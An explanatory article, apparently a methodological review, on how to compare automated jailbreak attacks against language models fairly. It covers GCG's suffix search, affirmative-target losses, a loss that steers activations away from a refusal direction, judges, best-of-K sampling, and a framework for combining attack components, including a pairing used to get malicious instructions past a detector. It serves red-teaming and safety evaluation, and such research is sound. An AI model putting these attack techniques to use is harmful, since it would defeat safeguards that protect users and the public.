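# Comparing automated jailbreak attacks fairly: separating the search algorithm from the objective

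## What an automated jailbreak attack is made of

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People found the early jailbreaks by hand, setting up scenarios and rewording requests until something worked. An automated jailbreak attack uses a search program instead. The program inserts a short piece of text, called the trigger, into the prompt and keeps changing it in ways that bring the model closer to complying.

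The main reason to automate jailbreaks is to save labour. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that hand-made jailbreaks take a lot of manual effort, and they add on the paper's web page that model providers can often patch them easily. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), who present a software framework for building automated attacks in *TROPT*, still count human attackers as a strong baseline, though one that scales badly. Some automated attacks ask a second language model to propose prompts, which limits the search to what that model would write. Others train a model specifically to write attacks, which takes a lot of computation. A discrete search works directly on the text of the trigger and needs no training beforehand. Defenders also use discrete search to benchmark their safeguards and to produce examples for training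 more robust models.

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function that takes the request and the response and returns 1 or 0. They give a hypothetical example in which a new method scores 0.65 on a system where an existing method scores 0.40. The scores correctly describe those runs, but they are not enough to show that the new method is better, partly because of how such attacks are put together.

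### The four parts of a recipe

Ben-Tov and Sharif write the search as an optimisation problem. With slightly changed letters, it reads

$$t^{*} = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(a_i \oplus t \oplus b_i),\; y_i\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the model under attack and $t$ is the trigger. The text $a_i$ comes before the trigger and $b_i$ after it, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. Each prompt has a target $y_i$, typically the opening of a compliant answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ turns the model's output and the target into a single number, and the best trigger $t^{*}$ is the one with the smallest total loss over all $N$ prompts. The search fits a trigger to one request if $N = 1$, or looks for a single trigger that works on many if $N$ is larger. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the triggers that the tester allows, which in Ben-Tov and Sharif's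 benchmark were strings of 20 tokens with no special or non-ASCII characters.

Their framework divides an attack into four parts, and a full combination of the four is a recipe:

- the model;
- the loss;
- the optimiser, meaning the search algorithm;
- the inputs with their targets, which include the wording around the trigger and the place where the trigger goes.

The optimiser is the only one of these without a symbol in the formula. The formula defines the best trigger, and the optimiser is the procedure that searches for it. No procedure can check every candidate, because a 20-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{90}$ possible values. Every optimiser therefore returns the best trigger it found, and two optimisers will return different triggers for the same problem.

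The judge does not appear in the formula at all. An attack minimises one quantity, and its designers then report another.

### Tokens, gradients and access

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Because a trigger consists of tokens, the search has to change it by swapping one whole token for another, whereas an attack on an image classifier can change a pixel's value slightly.

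Gradients help choose which tokens to swap in. The gradient of the loss at a given position estimates, for every token in the vocabulary at once, how the loss would change if that token were placed there. The estimate is a linear approximation and is often wrong for a change as large as swapping a token, so optimisers tend to use it to shortlist candidates and then compute the true loss for each.

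Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may be plain text or may include some of the model's probabilities. The loss has access requirements separate from the optimiser's. Some losses, for example, are computed from the model's internal activations. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's framework, several gradient-free optimisers still need an open-weight model when used with the standard loss, because that loss requires the probability of every target token, which an ordinary text interface does not provide. Attackers can get around this restriction with a transfer attack, optimising the trigger on one model and then using it on another.

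### The token-forcing loss

Ideally the loss would measure how likely the model is to give any harmful answer at all. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this ideal down, as the negative logarithm of the summed probability of all harmful responses, and point out that nobody can compute it, since the number of such responses explodes with their length. Most attacks use a stand-in. They pick a target string, usually an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and measure how improbable the model finds it:

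$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p\,(y_j \mid a \oplus t \oplus b \oplus y_{<j})$$

The target has $H$ tokens, $y_j$ is the $j$-th token, and $y_{<j}$ is the target tokens before it. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new attack algorithms, calls this the token-forcing loss; other work often calls it the cross-entropy loss. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05 and the whole string has a probability of about 0.35.

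Zou and colleagues chose an opening that repeats the request as the target, in the hope that a model that has begun to comply will carry on. A complete harmful text would be too narrow a target, because many different answers would serve, and the first word alone would be too loose, because a trigger could get a "Sure" by asking for a joke instead. An experimenter can test the assumption that the model will carry on.

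### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The reference attack in this literature is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. *Claudini* counts more than 30 descendants of it. GCG starts from a 20-token suffix. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for every position, draws 512 candidates that each change one token, computes the exact loss of each and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues ran it for 500 steps. An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically but picks a single position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same batch size and shortlist, so their comparison comes close to a test of the optimiser alone. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of individual requests and GCG on 56%. When a single suffix was optimised on 25 requests together, the rates were 36%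 for AutoPrompt and 88% for GCG. On Vicuna-7B, which both methods broke easily, the rates on individual requests were 95% and 99%. The complete GCG attack also includes the affirmative target and a procedure for optimising over several requests and several models at once, and its designers credit its reliability to the combination.

### One request from search to verdict

Ben-Tov and Sharif illustrate their software with a mild request, how to pick a lock. The recipe places the request and a string of filler tokens in the user's message, wraps the message in the model's chat format and sets an affirmative opening as the target. The optimiser then replaces the filler tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran GCG for 500 steps against Gemma-3-12B on harmful requests from a public dataset. Runs took about an hour on one GPU and ended with an average loss of about 0.6.

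After the search, the model receives the request and the finished trigger and writes a response. When the attack computed the loss, it supplied the earlier target tokens and measured only the probability of the next one. Now the model has to generate the opening without those tokens, and then the rest of the response.

The last component is the judge, the rule or model that determines whether an attack succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a simple rule that counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule counts gibberish as a success. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate for GCG on a small Qwen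 model of 93.3% using refusal phrases and 62.6% using GPT-4o as the judge.

### Where the chain can break

The optimiser may fail to bring the loss down. Zou and colleagues set four optimisers the task of making Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful string, a task in which low loss and success nearly coincide:

| Optimiser | Final loss | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 5.0 | 0% |
| PEZ | 4.5 | 0% |
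| AutoPrompt | 0.9 | 3% |
| GCG | 0.3 | 57% |

A high final loss can also come from an awkward target, and the loss alone doesn't show whether the target or the search is the problem. Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and seldom with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues changed the target's opening to match and reran GCG with the same search algorithm, the final losses fell and the success rate rose. *FLRT* (2024) likewise warns that an optimiser needs much less effort to force an opening with "Here".

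An attack can also fail when the search reaches a low loss, because the model's answer can still be harmless. Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled every response by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the response answered the request completely and faithfully. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 rarely refused outright and typically started with the target string, then gave an incomplete or irrelevant answer. Across the runs, lower loss went with fewer refusals but more of these incomplete or irrelevant answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

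They then removed the optimiser from the experiment by writing the target string into the start of the response, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and letting the model continue. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, so a better search could not have fixed the problem. *FLRT* describes the same behaviour in Llama-2 and Phi-3, which can reverse course after an affirmative opening.

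Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide a badly fitted first token. *Don't Say No* (2024) compared 50 triggers from one stage of a search, found that those with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate, and suggests this problem as the explanation. Suppose the model gives the first of ten target tokens a probability of 0.05 and the other nine 0.99 each. The average loss per token is then only about 0.31, but the model will begin with the target only about once in twenty attempts.

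A low loss on one request may also not carry over to others. *Claudini* reports a test of three existing methods against an open-weight model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Each method optimised a trigger on one request, and the trigger was then tested on 40 new ones. The loss was 0.03 or less on the original request but between 0.91 and 1.23 on the new requests, where success rates ranged from 30% to 48%. The method with the lowest loss in training had the lowest success rate on the new requests. Three methods and a single training request are weak evidence for a general rule, but Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they tried triggers on other models. Late in a run, the loss levelled off while success on those models declined.

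Loss is still a useful guide. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 optimisers on four recent models, with the loss and targets fixed, and the ranking by loss agreed closely with the ranking by jailbreak success (a rank correlation of 0.90). This is compatible with what Zhu and colleagues found, because averages over optimisers that range from very weak to strong can show a clear trend even when individual runs of one fairly strong optimiser show almost none. The correlation does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

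### What a higher success rate leaves open

Papers that introduce a new attack usually compare the whole attack with an older one. Ben-Tov and Sharif observe that a growing number of GCG variants claim improvements over each other, but each is tested on different models and settings and often adds extras such as a special loss, so it remains unclear how well the optimiser itself performs. For example, *TAO-Attack* (2026) replaces the token-forcing loss with two losses, one that encourages the harmful opening and one that penalises answers that only look harmful, and switches between them during the run. It also changes how GCG selects candidate tokens. If the complete attack beats GCG, the improvement could come from the losses, the new selection rule, or a benefit that appears only when they are combined. One of the changes could even make the attack worse, with the other more than compensating.

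Changing a part of an attack other than the optimiser can greatly raise its success rate. Zhu and colleagues kept GCG and replaced only its target strings, choosing openings that each model produces readily and tends to follow with a full answer. In the body of the paper, this raises success on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%. The abstract reports a rise from 14% to 80% and attributes it to the new targets, but in the body, success reaches 80% only when the attack is also allowed to write the entire prompt instead of a suffix.

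## Stating the claim and the quantity to be compared

Someone who compares two success rates may want to conclude that one optimiser searches better than another, that one loss is a better objective, that one complete attack succeeds more often, or that one model is safer. Papers often conflate these claims, but each needs its own experiment in which only one thing changes.

| Claim | What changes | What stays the same | What to compare |
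|---|---|---|---|
| This optimiser searches better | Optimiser | Loss, model, requests, target strings, allowed triggers, budget | Final loss, then success rate |
| This loss is a better objective | Loss | Optimiser, model, requests, allowed triggers, budget, judge | Success rate |
| This complete attack succeeds more often | Any part of the attack | Model and its settings, requests, attacker's access, number of attempts, budget, judge | Success rate |
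| This model is safer | Model | Requests, attack procedure, number of attempts, judge | Success rate |

A claim about an optimiser is a claim about how well it minimises a loss, so the final loss is a direct test of it. Deciding which of two losses is the better guide to a jailbreak requires comparing the model's responses, because the losses have different scales and a value of 0.3 on one has no equivalent on the other. Comparing complete attacks helps someone decide which attack to run.

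Keeping the attack the same across two models is difficult. If the tester optimises triggers on one model and tries them on both, the second model faces only a transferred attack, while the first faces a direct one. Rerunning the search on each model fixes this, but the comparison can still be uneven because a target that begins with "Sure" suits some models and hampers the search on Llama-3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so the rate can change even when the model does not.

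Kaur also shows that an attack can have a high success rate and still be a poor test of safety. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of attempts against both safe and unsafe models. A failed attempt then gives no information about whether the model is safe. If the attack instead succeeded on only 10% of attempts against safe models, a failure would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one.

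*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models under the same attack, which randomly shuffles and capitalises characters in a request until some version works or the attempts run out. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 98.0% of requests against Llama-2-7B and on 14.0% after the paper's defence was applied. On Gemma-2-2B, the defence lowered the rate from 82.0% to 12.0%, while two rival defences lowered it to 8.0% and 10.0%. These figures support a claim about safety against this attack with this many attempts, and the defences could rank differently under another attack.

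### Success rates as estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a framework from statistics and from measurement theory in the social sciences. They start with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but the researchers want to use them to estimate survival among patients in general. The quantity being estimated is called the estimand. Calling the new treatment superior is a further claim, because side effects and cost may also matter, and a larger trial that measured only survival would not show how much they matter.

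For jailbreaks, the estimand is a probability of success. Chouldechova and colleagues define it through a probabilistic threat model, which has three components:

- a success criterion $s$, which gives the correct verdict on whether a response to a request is undesirable, such as an expert's ruling on whether it breaks a company's policy;
- a distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, the population of harmful requests that the claim is about;
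- the conditions, which include the attacker's access and resources and the attack method.

In the simplest case, the attack turns each request $q$ into a prompt $\tau(q)$ and the model $\mathcal{M}$ gives one response. The estimand is then

$$\alpha = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s\big(q, \mathcal{M}(\tau(q))\big) = 1 \,\big]$$

No tester can compute $\alpha$ exactly. In practice, a list of $n$ requests replaces the population and a judge $J$ replaces the correct verdict:

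$$\widehat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(q_i, \mathcal{M}(\tau(q_i))\big)$$

The reported attack success rate counts requests, not attempts, so when an attack makes several attempts at a request, the evaluation needs a rule for combining their outcomes into one verdict. A more lenient rule raises the rate even if the attack and the model stay the same.

The framework sets two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. Confidence intervals and significance tests do not help, because they address chance variation in the estimates, not a mismatch between the quantities being estimated.

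Measurement validity means that each success rate measures its estimand. It can fail because of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten requests that a large evaluation study by Chu and colleagues had classified as political activities, and checked them against the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model violates the policy. Validity can also fail if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's responses than on another's.

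A definition of an undesirable response can be precise without being useful. For example, a tester could define it as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure this without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

### Generation Exploitation and GCG

The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues depends on a model's responses being partly random. A model usually draws each next token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make improbable tokens more likely.

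The Generation Exploitation attack leaves the request unchanged and varies these settings. Huang and colleagues reported that it had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama-2-13B-Chat, against 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. The same classifier scored both attacks, but the two rates came from different procedures.

For Generation Exploitation, the experimenters used 49 configurations of the sampling settings and drew 8 responses under each, which makes 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps, took the final suffix and generated a single response. If the judge is treated as correct and allowed to look at all 392 responses, the two estimands are

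$$\alpha_{\text{GE}} = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \max_{k \le 8}\ s\big(q, \mathcal{M}_{\phi}(q)_k\big) = 1\Big]$$

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}} = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s\big(q, \mathcal{M}_{\phi_0}(\tau_{500}(q))\big) = 1\,\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of 49 configurations, $\phi_0$ is the single configuration used with GCG, and $k$ numbers the responses. Since $s$ is always 0 or 1, a maximum of 1 means that at least one response succeeded. Letting the judge see every response is a mild simplification, since selection by the scoring model lowered the success rate only modestly in a replication.

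The 0.89 figure estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, which is best-of-K success with $K = 392$. The 0.31 figure estimates one-shot success, the chance that a single response succeeds.

The effect of $K$ follows from a short calculation. Suppose each response to a given request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One response fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

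$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. A request that the model answers harmfully once in a hundred tries will almost always count as a success. Other values show how quickly the probability grows:

| Success per response | $K=1$ | $K=8$ | $K=50$ | $K=392$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
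| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per response on every request would thus score 0.32 with 392 responses per request, about the same as GCG scored with one.

We can't tell from the published figures whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more coherent comparison, in which the tester tries 392 of the 500 suffixes a GCG run goes through and counts the request as a success if any of those 392 works.

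### What repeated sampling adds

The high score for Generation Exploitation could come from drawing many responses, or from particular configurations that make the model more likely to comply. To separate these explanations, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with the original 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 configurations, and added runs at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

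On the 13B model, one-shot success stayed near 0.2 in most configurations, moving away from it only at the highest temperatures. Best-of-49 success, however, rose with temperature and with the other settings that admit less probable tokens. They conclude that high scores come from combining very random sampling with a best-of-K rule, not from the settings alone. This is less clear for the 7B model, where one-shot success also rose noticeably with temperature.

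Best-of-K success can rise while average one-shot success stays the same because requests differ in how easily they succeed. Suppose average one-shot success is 0.2. If the model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, best-of-49 success is also 0.2. If it instead complies with each request a fifth of the time, best-of-49 success is over 0.999. In the replication, higher temperatures lowered the success probability of many requests but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it. The average barely changed, but more requests had a realistic chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

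For the same reason, a tester cannot calculate a best-of-K rate by putting the average one-shot rate into $1-(1-p)^K$, a shortcut that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn against in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The formula applies to one request at a time. Because its curve flattens as $p$ grows, using the average overestimates the rate whenever requests differ in difficulty.

Calculating separately for each request can produce the opposite error. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict success within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. The simple method applies the formula to each request's observed success frequency and averages the results. Its predictions missed the true rate by 12.04 percentage points on average and were mostly too low. A request with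 no success in the first 100 attempts gets an estimated probability of zero, so the formula predicts no success for any number of attempts.

They did better by assuming that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the success rate is then approximately

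$$1 - C\,N^{-a}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The share of requests that withstand every attempt shrinks as a power of $N$. If $a = 0.4$, for example, doubling the number of attempts removes about a quarter of the requests still standing. This shrinkage is much slower than it would be if all requests were equally difficult, because the hardest requests are the ones left. A version of the method that also uses the observed success rate at 100 attempts had an average error of 1.66 points. The fitted parameters belong to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and would have to be estimated again for another.

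### Unmodified requests as a baseline

If repeating a request often enough can produce a high success rate, an attack that gets many attempts should at least beat sending the plain request the same number of times. Published baselines often get fewer attempts than the attacks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing around 50 attempts per request, but sampled only one response to each unmodified request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 0.31 for this baseline and 0.88 for the best jailbreak.

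Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 requests from Llama-2-7B-Chat at a temperature of 2.0, without any jailbreak. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most of the jailbreaks in the original study had scored below 0.6 on this model.

The 0.83 and the 0.88 are not directly comparable because different judges produced them, though Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The temperature of 2.0 is also far above ordinary use and makes a model more likely to produce incoherent text, which some judges count as success. In addition, several of the political requests among the 160 were hardly harmful. The result is still good evidence that a one-response baseline is too weak, but it does little to show that resampling matches the best jailbreak.

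Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions. They used 50 unmodified harmful requests from a public dataset and a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. With one response per request, Llama-2-7B complied with none of the requests according to all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model with written scoring instructions. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge, but even the lowest figure is a large increase from zero.

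In the same study, GCG scored 18% on this model with one response per request, according to the judge with written instructions. That score isn't directly comparable to the 50% for plain repetition, which used a hundred responses per request. Concluding from these two scores that repetition is the better attack would repeat the mistake in the Generation Exploitation comparison, with the roles reversed.

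Nguyen and colleagues recommend two baselines. If an attack gets five responses per request, the tester should send the unmodified request once and also five times, with the same settings. The difference in success rate between the two baselines is the gain from extra attempts, and the difference between the five-attempt baseline and the attack is the gain from changing the prompt. Recording the outcome for every request also shows which requests succeed without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a tougher baseline for best-of-K claims, the attack that randomly alters characters in the request before each attempt.

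### The case for counting retries

Best-of-K is still a legitimate measure, because an attacker who wants harmful instructions needs only one good answer and can automate thousands of attempts. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that one-shot success understates the real risk, and that success within a large number of attempts measures it more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) calls this a capability-based perspective, which concerns what a model can be made to produce rather than what it produces on one occasion. In that study, the measured success rate rose with the number of responses, and much of the increase came in going from a small number to a moderate one.

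This argument is compatible with the criticism of Generation Exploitation. A best-of-$K$ comparison makes sense if both attacks get the same $K$. One-shot success is better suited to a system that locks an account after a refused request, and best-of-$K$ to a model that an attacker can run privately without limit. An attacker running the model privately also has to find the successful response among the failures, which Generation Exploitation did with a scoring model.

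Even when two attacks are compared at the same $K$, the value of $K$ can determine which one does better. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with the attack that randomly alters characters and with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM was ahead after one attempt, but random alteration had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, random alteration had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A claim that either attack is more effective therefore needs to specify the number of attempts. Plotting success against $K$ avoids having to choose a single value.

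Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that hides the request in layers of fiction and one that repeatedly rewords it, and found that their ranking reversed when the response limits changed. When the fiction attack had one response and the rewording attack had up to 25, their success rates were 32% and 64%. When both had at most five, the rates were 66% and 16%. The rewording attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the experiment, a single run on 50 requests, shows that the ranking is fragile but not which change was responsible.

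Attacks that produce the same number of responses may also differ in effort, since one may search for a trigger for hours and another may not search at all. For this reason, the toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records the effort spent on search separately from the effort spent on sampling.

### What to declare in advance

The number of attempts is one of several choices that change the quantity being estimated. Testers should record these choices before the first run, because someone who makes them after seeing the results can pick the combination that favours a preferred attack.

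**One-shot or best-of-K.** For best-of-K, the declaration should include $K$, the sampling settings, any early-stopping rule and the method for choosing among responses. Naming the metric is not enough, because the same name can refer to different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for success with at least one of several attempts on a request, while the designers of the GPTFuzzer attack use it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak prompt over all requests.

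**Final or best trigger.** A search passes through hundreds of triggers, and the last one may not be the most successful. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found successful suffixes in the middle of GCG runs, more of them on Vicuna-7B than on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A tester can evaluate the final trigger, the trigger with the lowest loss, or every trigger in the run. If an attack counts as successful when any of its triggers works, the result is another best-of-K rate, where K is the number of triggers rather than the number of repeated responses. *AdversariaLLM* evaluates every step by default, so a tester can compute all these rates from the same run. If the judge's verdicts determine which trigger is best, the judge is part of the attack, and a fair comparison must let the competing attack use the judge in the same way.

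**Per-request or universal trigger.** With a fixed set of triggers $\mathcal{T}$, a tester can allow a different trigger for each request or require one trigger for all of them. In the formulas, the maximum moves from inside the probability to outside it:

$$\Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} s\big(q, \mathcal{M}(q \oplus t)\big) = 1\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\ \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s\big(q, \mathcal{M}(q \oplus t)\big) = 1\,\big]$$

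Suppose ten triggers each work on a different tenth of the requests. Choosing the best trigger for each request gives a success rate of 1.0, while using the best single trigger for every request gives 0.1. The first rate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the second only when both are computed from the same set of triggers. When the triggers come from separate searches, the universal trigger can have the higher success rate, as it did for GCG on Llama 2 in the experiments by Zou and colleagues. For a universal trigger, researchers must also state whether they measured the success rate on the requests used in the search or on new ones, because a trigger chosen for doing best on one list of requests tends to do better on that list than on others.

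**Direct or transferred attack.** A direct attack runs its search on the target model itself, so any lead it has over a transferred attack may come from better access. "Transfer" can also mean applying an attack to new requests, so a report should specify whether the model, the requests or both were new.

Readers often cannot recover these choices. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers frequently define the success rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits its calculation. They ran their own experiments because recomputing a rate under a different rule requires the individual responses, and existing records were insufficient.

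A full declaration can be short. A tester might commit to estimating the probability that at least one of ten responses, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, gives usable help with a request from a stated population. The tester would also state that the search optimises a separate trigger for each request on the target model and that only the final trigger counts. The tester would then measure this probability for the new attack and for GCG, and draw ten responses to each unmodified request at the same temperature.

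## Building the attacks from interchangeable parts

To change only the optimiser, a tester needs software that keeps it separate from the other parts of the attack. But when researchers release attack code, it is usually a stand-alone program for one model and one purpose, with the search, the loss and the prompt format mixed together. If two such programs give different results, the difference could come from any part of them.

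Ben-Tov and Sharif built their framework, TROPT, to get around this. They rewrote 17 optimisers and 16 losses to follow a common pattern, so a tester can combine any optimiser with any compatible loss. The library also has more than 40 ready-made recipes, each labelled to show whether it reproduces a published attack or combines parts in a way the original researchers did not.

### What each component has to provide

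The model component inserts each candidate trigger into the prompt, applies the chat format, groups the inputs into batches, runs the model and computes losses and gradients. This keeps the code for the loss and the optimiser short.

A loss consists of a list of the model outputs it needs and a function that turns those outputs into one number per candidate. Ben-Tov and Sharif give the example of a loss for steering the model's internal activations away from a "refusal direction", an activation pattern associated with refusing. Its list includes the activations, and its function computes the dot product of the refusal direction with the last layer's activations at the last token. The code is a few lines long and works with any model component that supplies activations.

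An optimiser also lists the access it needs. Its one main method receives the prompt templates, a starting trigger and the targets. The example here is a deliberately naive random search. At each step it draws 512 random triggers, passes them to the model component, gets 512 losses back and keeps the best trigger if it beats the best so far. The search code doesn't refer to a particular loss, so a tester can replace the token-forcing loss with another without changing the search code.

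Moving the trigger from the end of the request to the beginning changes only the input component, which holds the prompt templates and their targets.

Each optimiser has its own file and shares no search code with the others. This repeats some code, but a reader can check a whole algorithm in one place, and fixing one optimiser can't accidentally change another.

The same parts also work outside jailbreaking. Ben-Tov and Sharif paired the GCG optimiser with a classification loss to get malicious instructions past a detector, and with a similarity loss to find a text prompt that would regenerate a given image.

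### Which optimisers accept which losses

Some combinations cannot run. A recipe needs all the access that its optimiser and its loss each require. GCG uses gradients, so its loss must be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how the loss responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the input. The token-forcing loss meets this condition because it comes directly from the model's probabilities. A judge's score does not, because the model must first write a response for the judge to score, and choosing specific tokens for that response breaks the chain of derivatives leading back to the trigger.

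The only information random search needs is which candidate has the lower loss. It can therefore minimise a judge's score, even through an interface that returns only text.

Two optimisers lie between these cases. PAL, a variant of GCG, can take its gradients from a second model and use the target model only to score candidates. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. The table shows what access to a language model each pairing requires in TROPT.

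| Optimiser | Token-forcing loss | Loss on internal activations | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Open weights | Open weights | Does not run |
| PAL with a second model's gradients | Open weights | Open weights | Open weights |
| RAL | Open weights | Open weights | Open weights |
| Random search | Open weights | Not listed as valid | Open weights or text-only interface |

Random search could in principle minimise any number, including a loss on internal activations. The restriction probably comes from the software, because TROPT's activation losses accept only tokens as input and its random search works with text. Ben-Tov and Sharif are inconsistent on this, since they also say the same pairing runs on open-weight models.

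GCG also can't directly use TROPT's loss based on the probability of a single token at the start of the response, because TROPT groups it with the non-differentiable losses that use the model's written output. A tester can still make GCG minimise the same quantity by using the token-forcing loss with a target one token long.

An invalid combination raises an error instead of producing a meaningless result. Ben-Tov and Sharif write in one passage that the error appears when the user assembles the components, and in another that it appears when the recipe runs, so it makes sense to try every pairing for a few steps before starting a long batch.

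The library has 15 optimiser configurations, nine losses and five kinds of model access, which can be combined into 113 valid recipes. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 33 of them. The other 80 are valid only in the sense that their parts are compatible.

These rules limit which experiments are possible. Comparing GCG with random search requires a loss that both accept, such as the token-forcing loss. Comparing the token-forcing loss with a judge's score requires an optimiser that works without gradients from the target, and the result may not hold for GCG. A tester who wants to try every combination of several optimisers and losses has to choose them so that each optimiser works with each loss.

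### How other tools divide an attack

The idea of splitting attacks into parts is older than GCG. *TextAttack* (2020) presents a library for attacks that edit a text in order to mislead a language-processing model, and builds each attack from four parts:

- a goal function, which determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded;
- constraints, which rule out unacceptable edits, for example with a grammar checker;
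- a transformation, which generates possible edits;
- a search method, which queries the model and selects among the edits.

TextAttack divides the search more finely than TROPT does. In TextAttack, GCG's gradient shortlist would be part of the transformation, and the rule of keeping the candidate with the lowest loss would be part of the search method. TROPT puts both in the optimiser, so a tester who wants to know whether a GCG variant's gain comes from better candidates or better selection has to look inside the optimiser.

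However, the goal function combines the score that guides the search with the test for success, and a jailbreak comparison must keep these separate. Combining them is reasonable for a classifier, where success means a wrong label and lowering the probability of the right label brings the attack closer to that. But in a jailbreak, the loss can fall while the response remains harmless.

A companion paper on the design of *TextAttack* (2020) explains that one goal function can serve every model with the same type of output. For instance, a goal function that reduces the overlap between a model's output and the correct output works on any model that turns one text into another. TROPT's losses follow the same principle.

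*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) used this kind of separation to check whether the objective affected its results. It attacked two text classifiers with two goal functions. If $f(x)_l$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $l$, they are

$$G_1 = 1 - f(x)_l$$

$$G_2 = -\max\Big(\log f(x)_l - \max_{l' \ne l}\log f(x)_{l'},\; -\kappa\Big)$$

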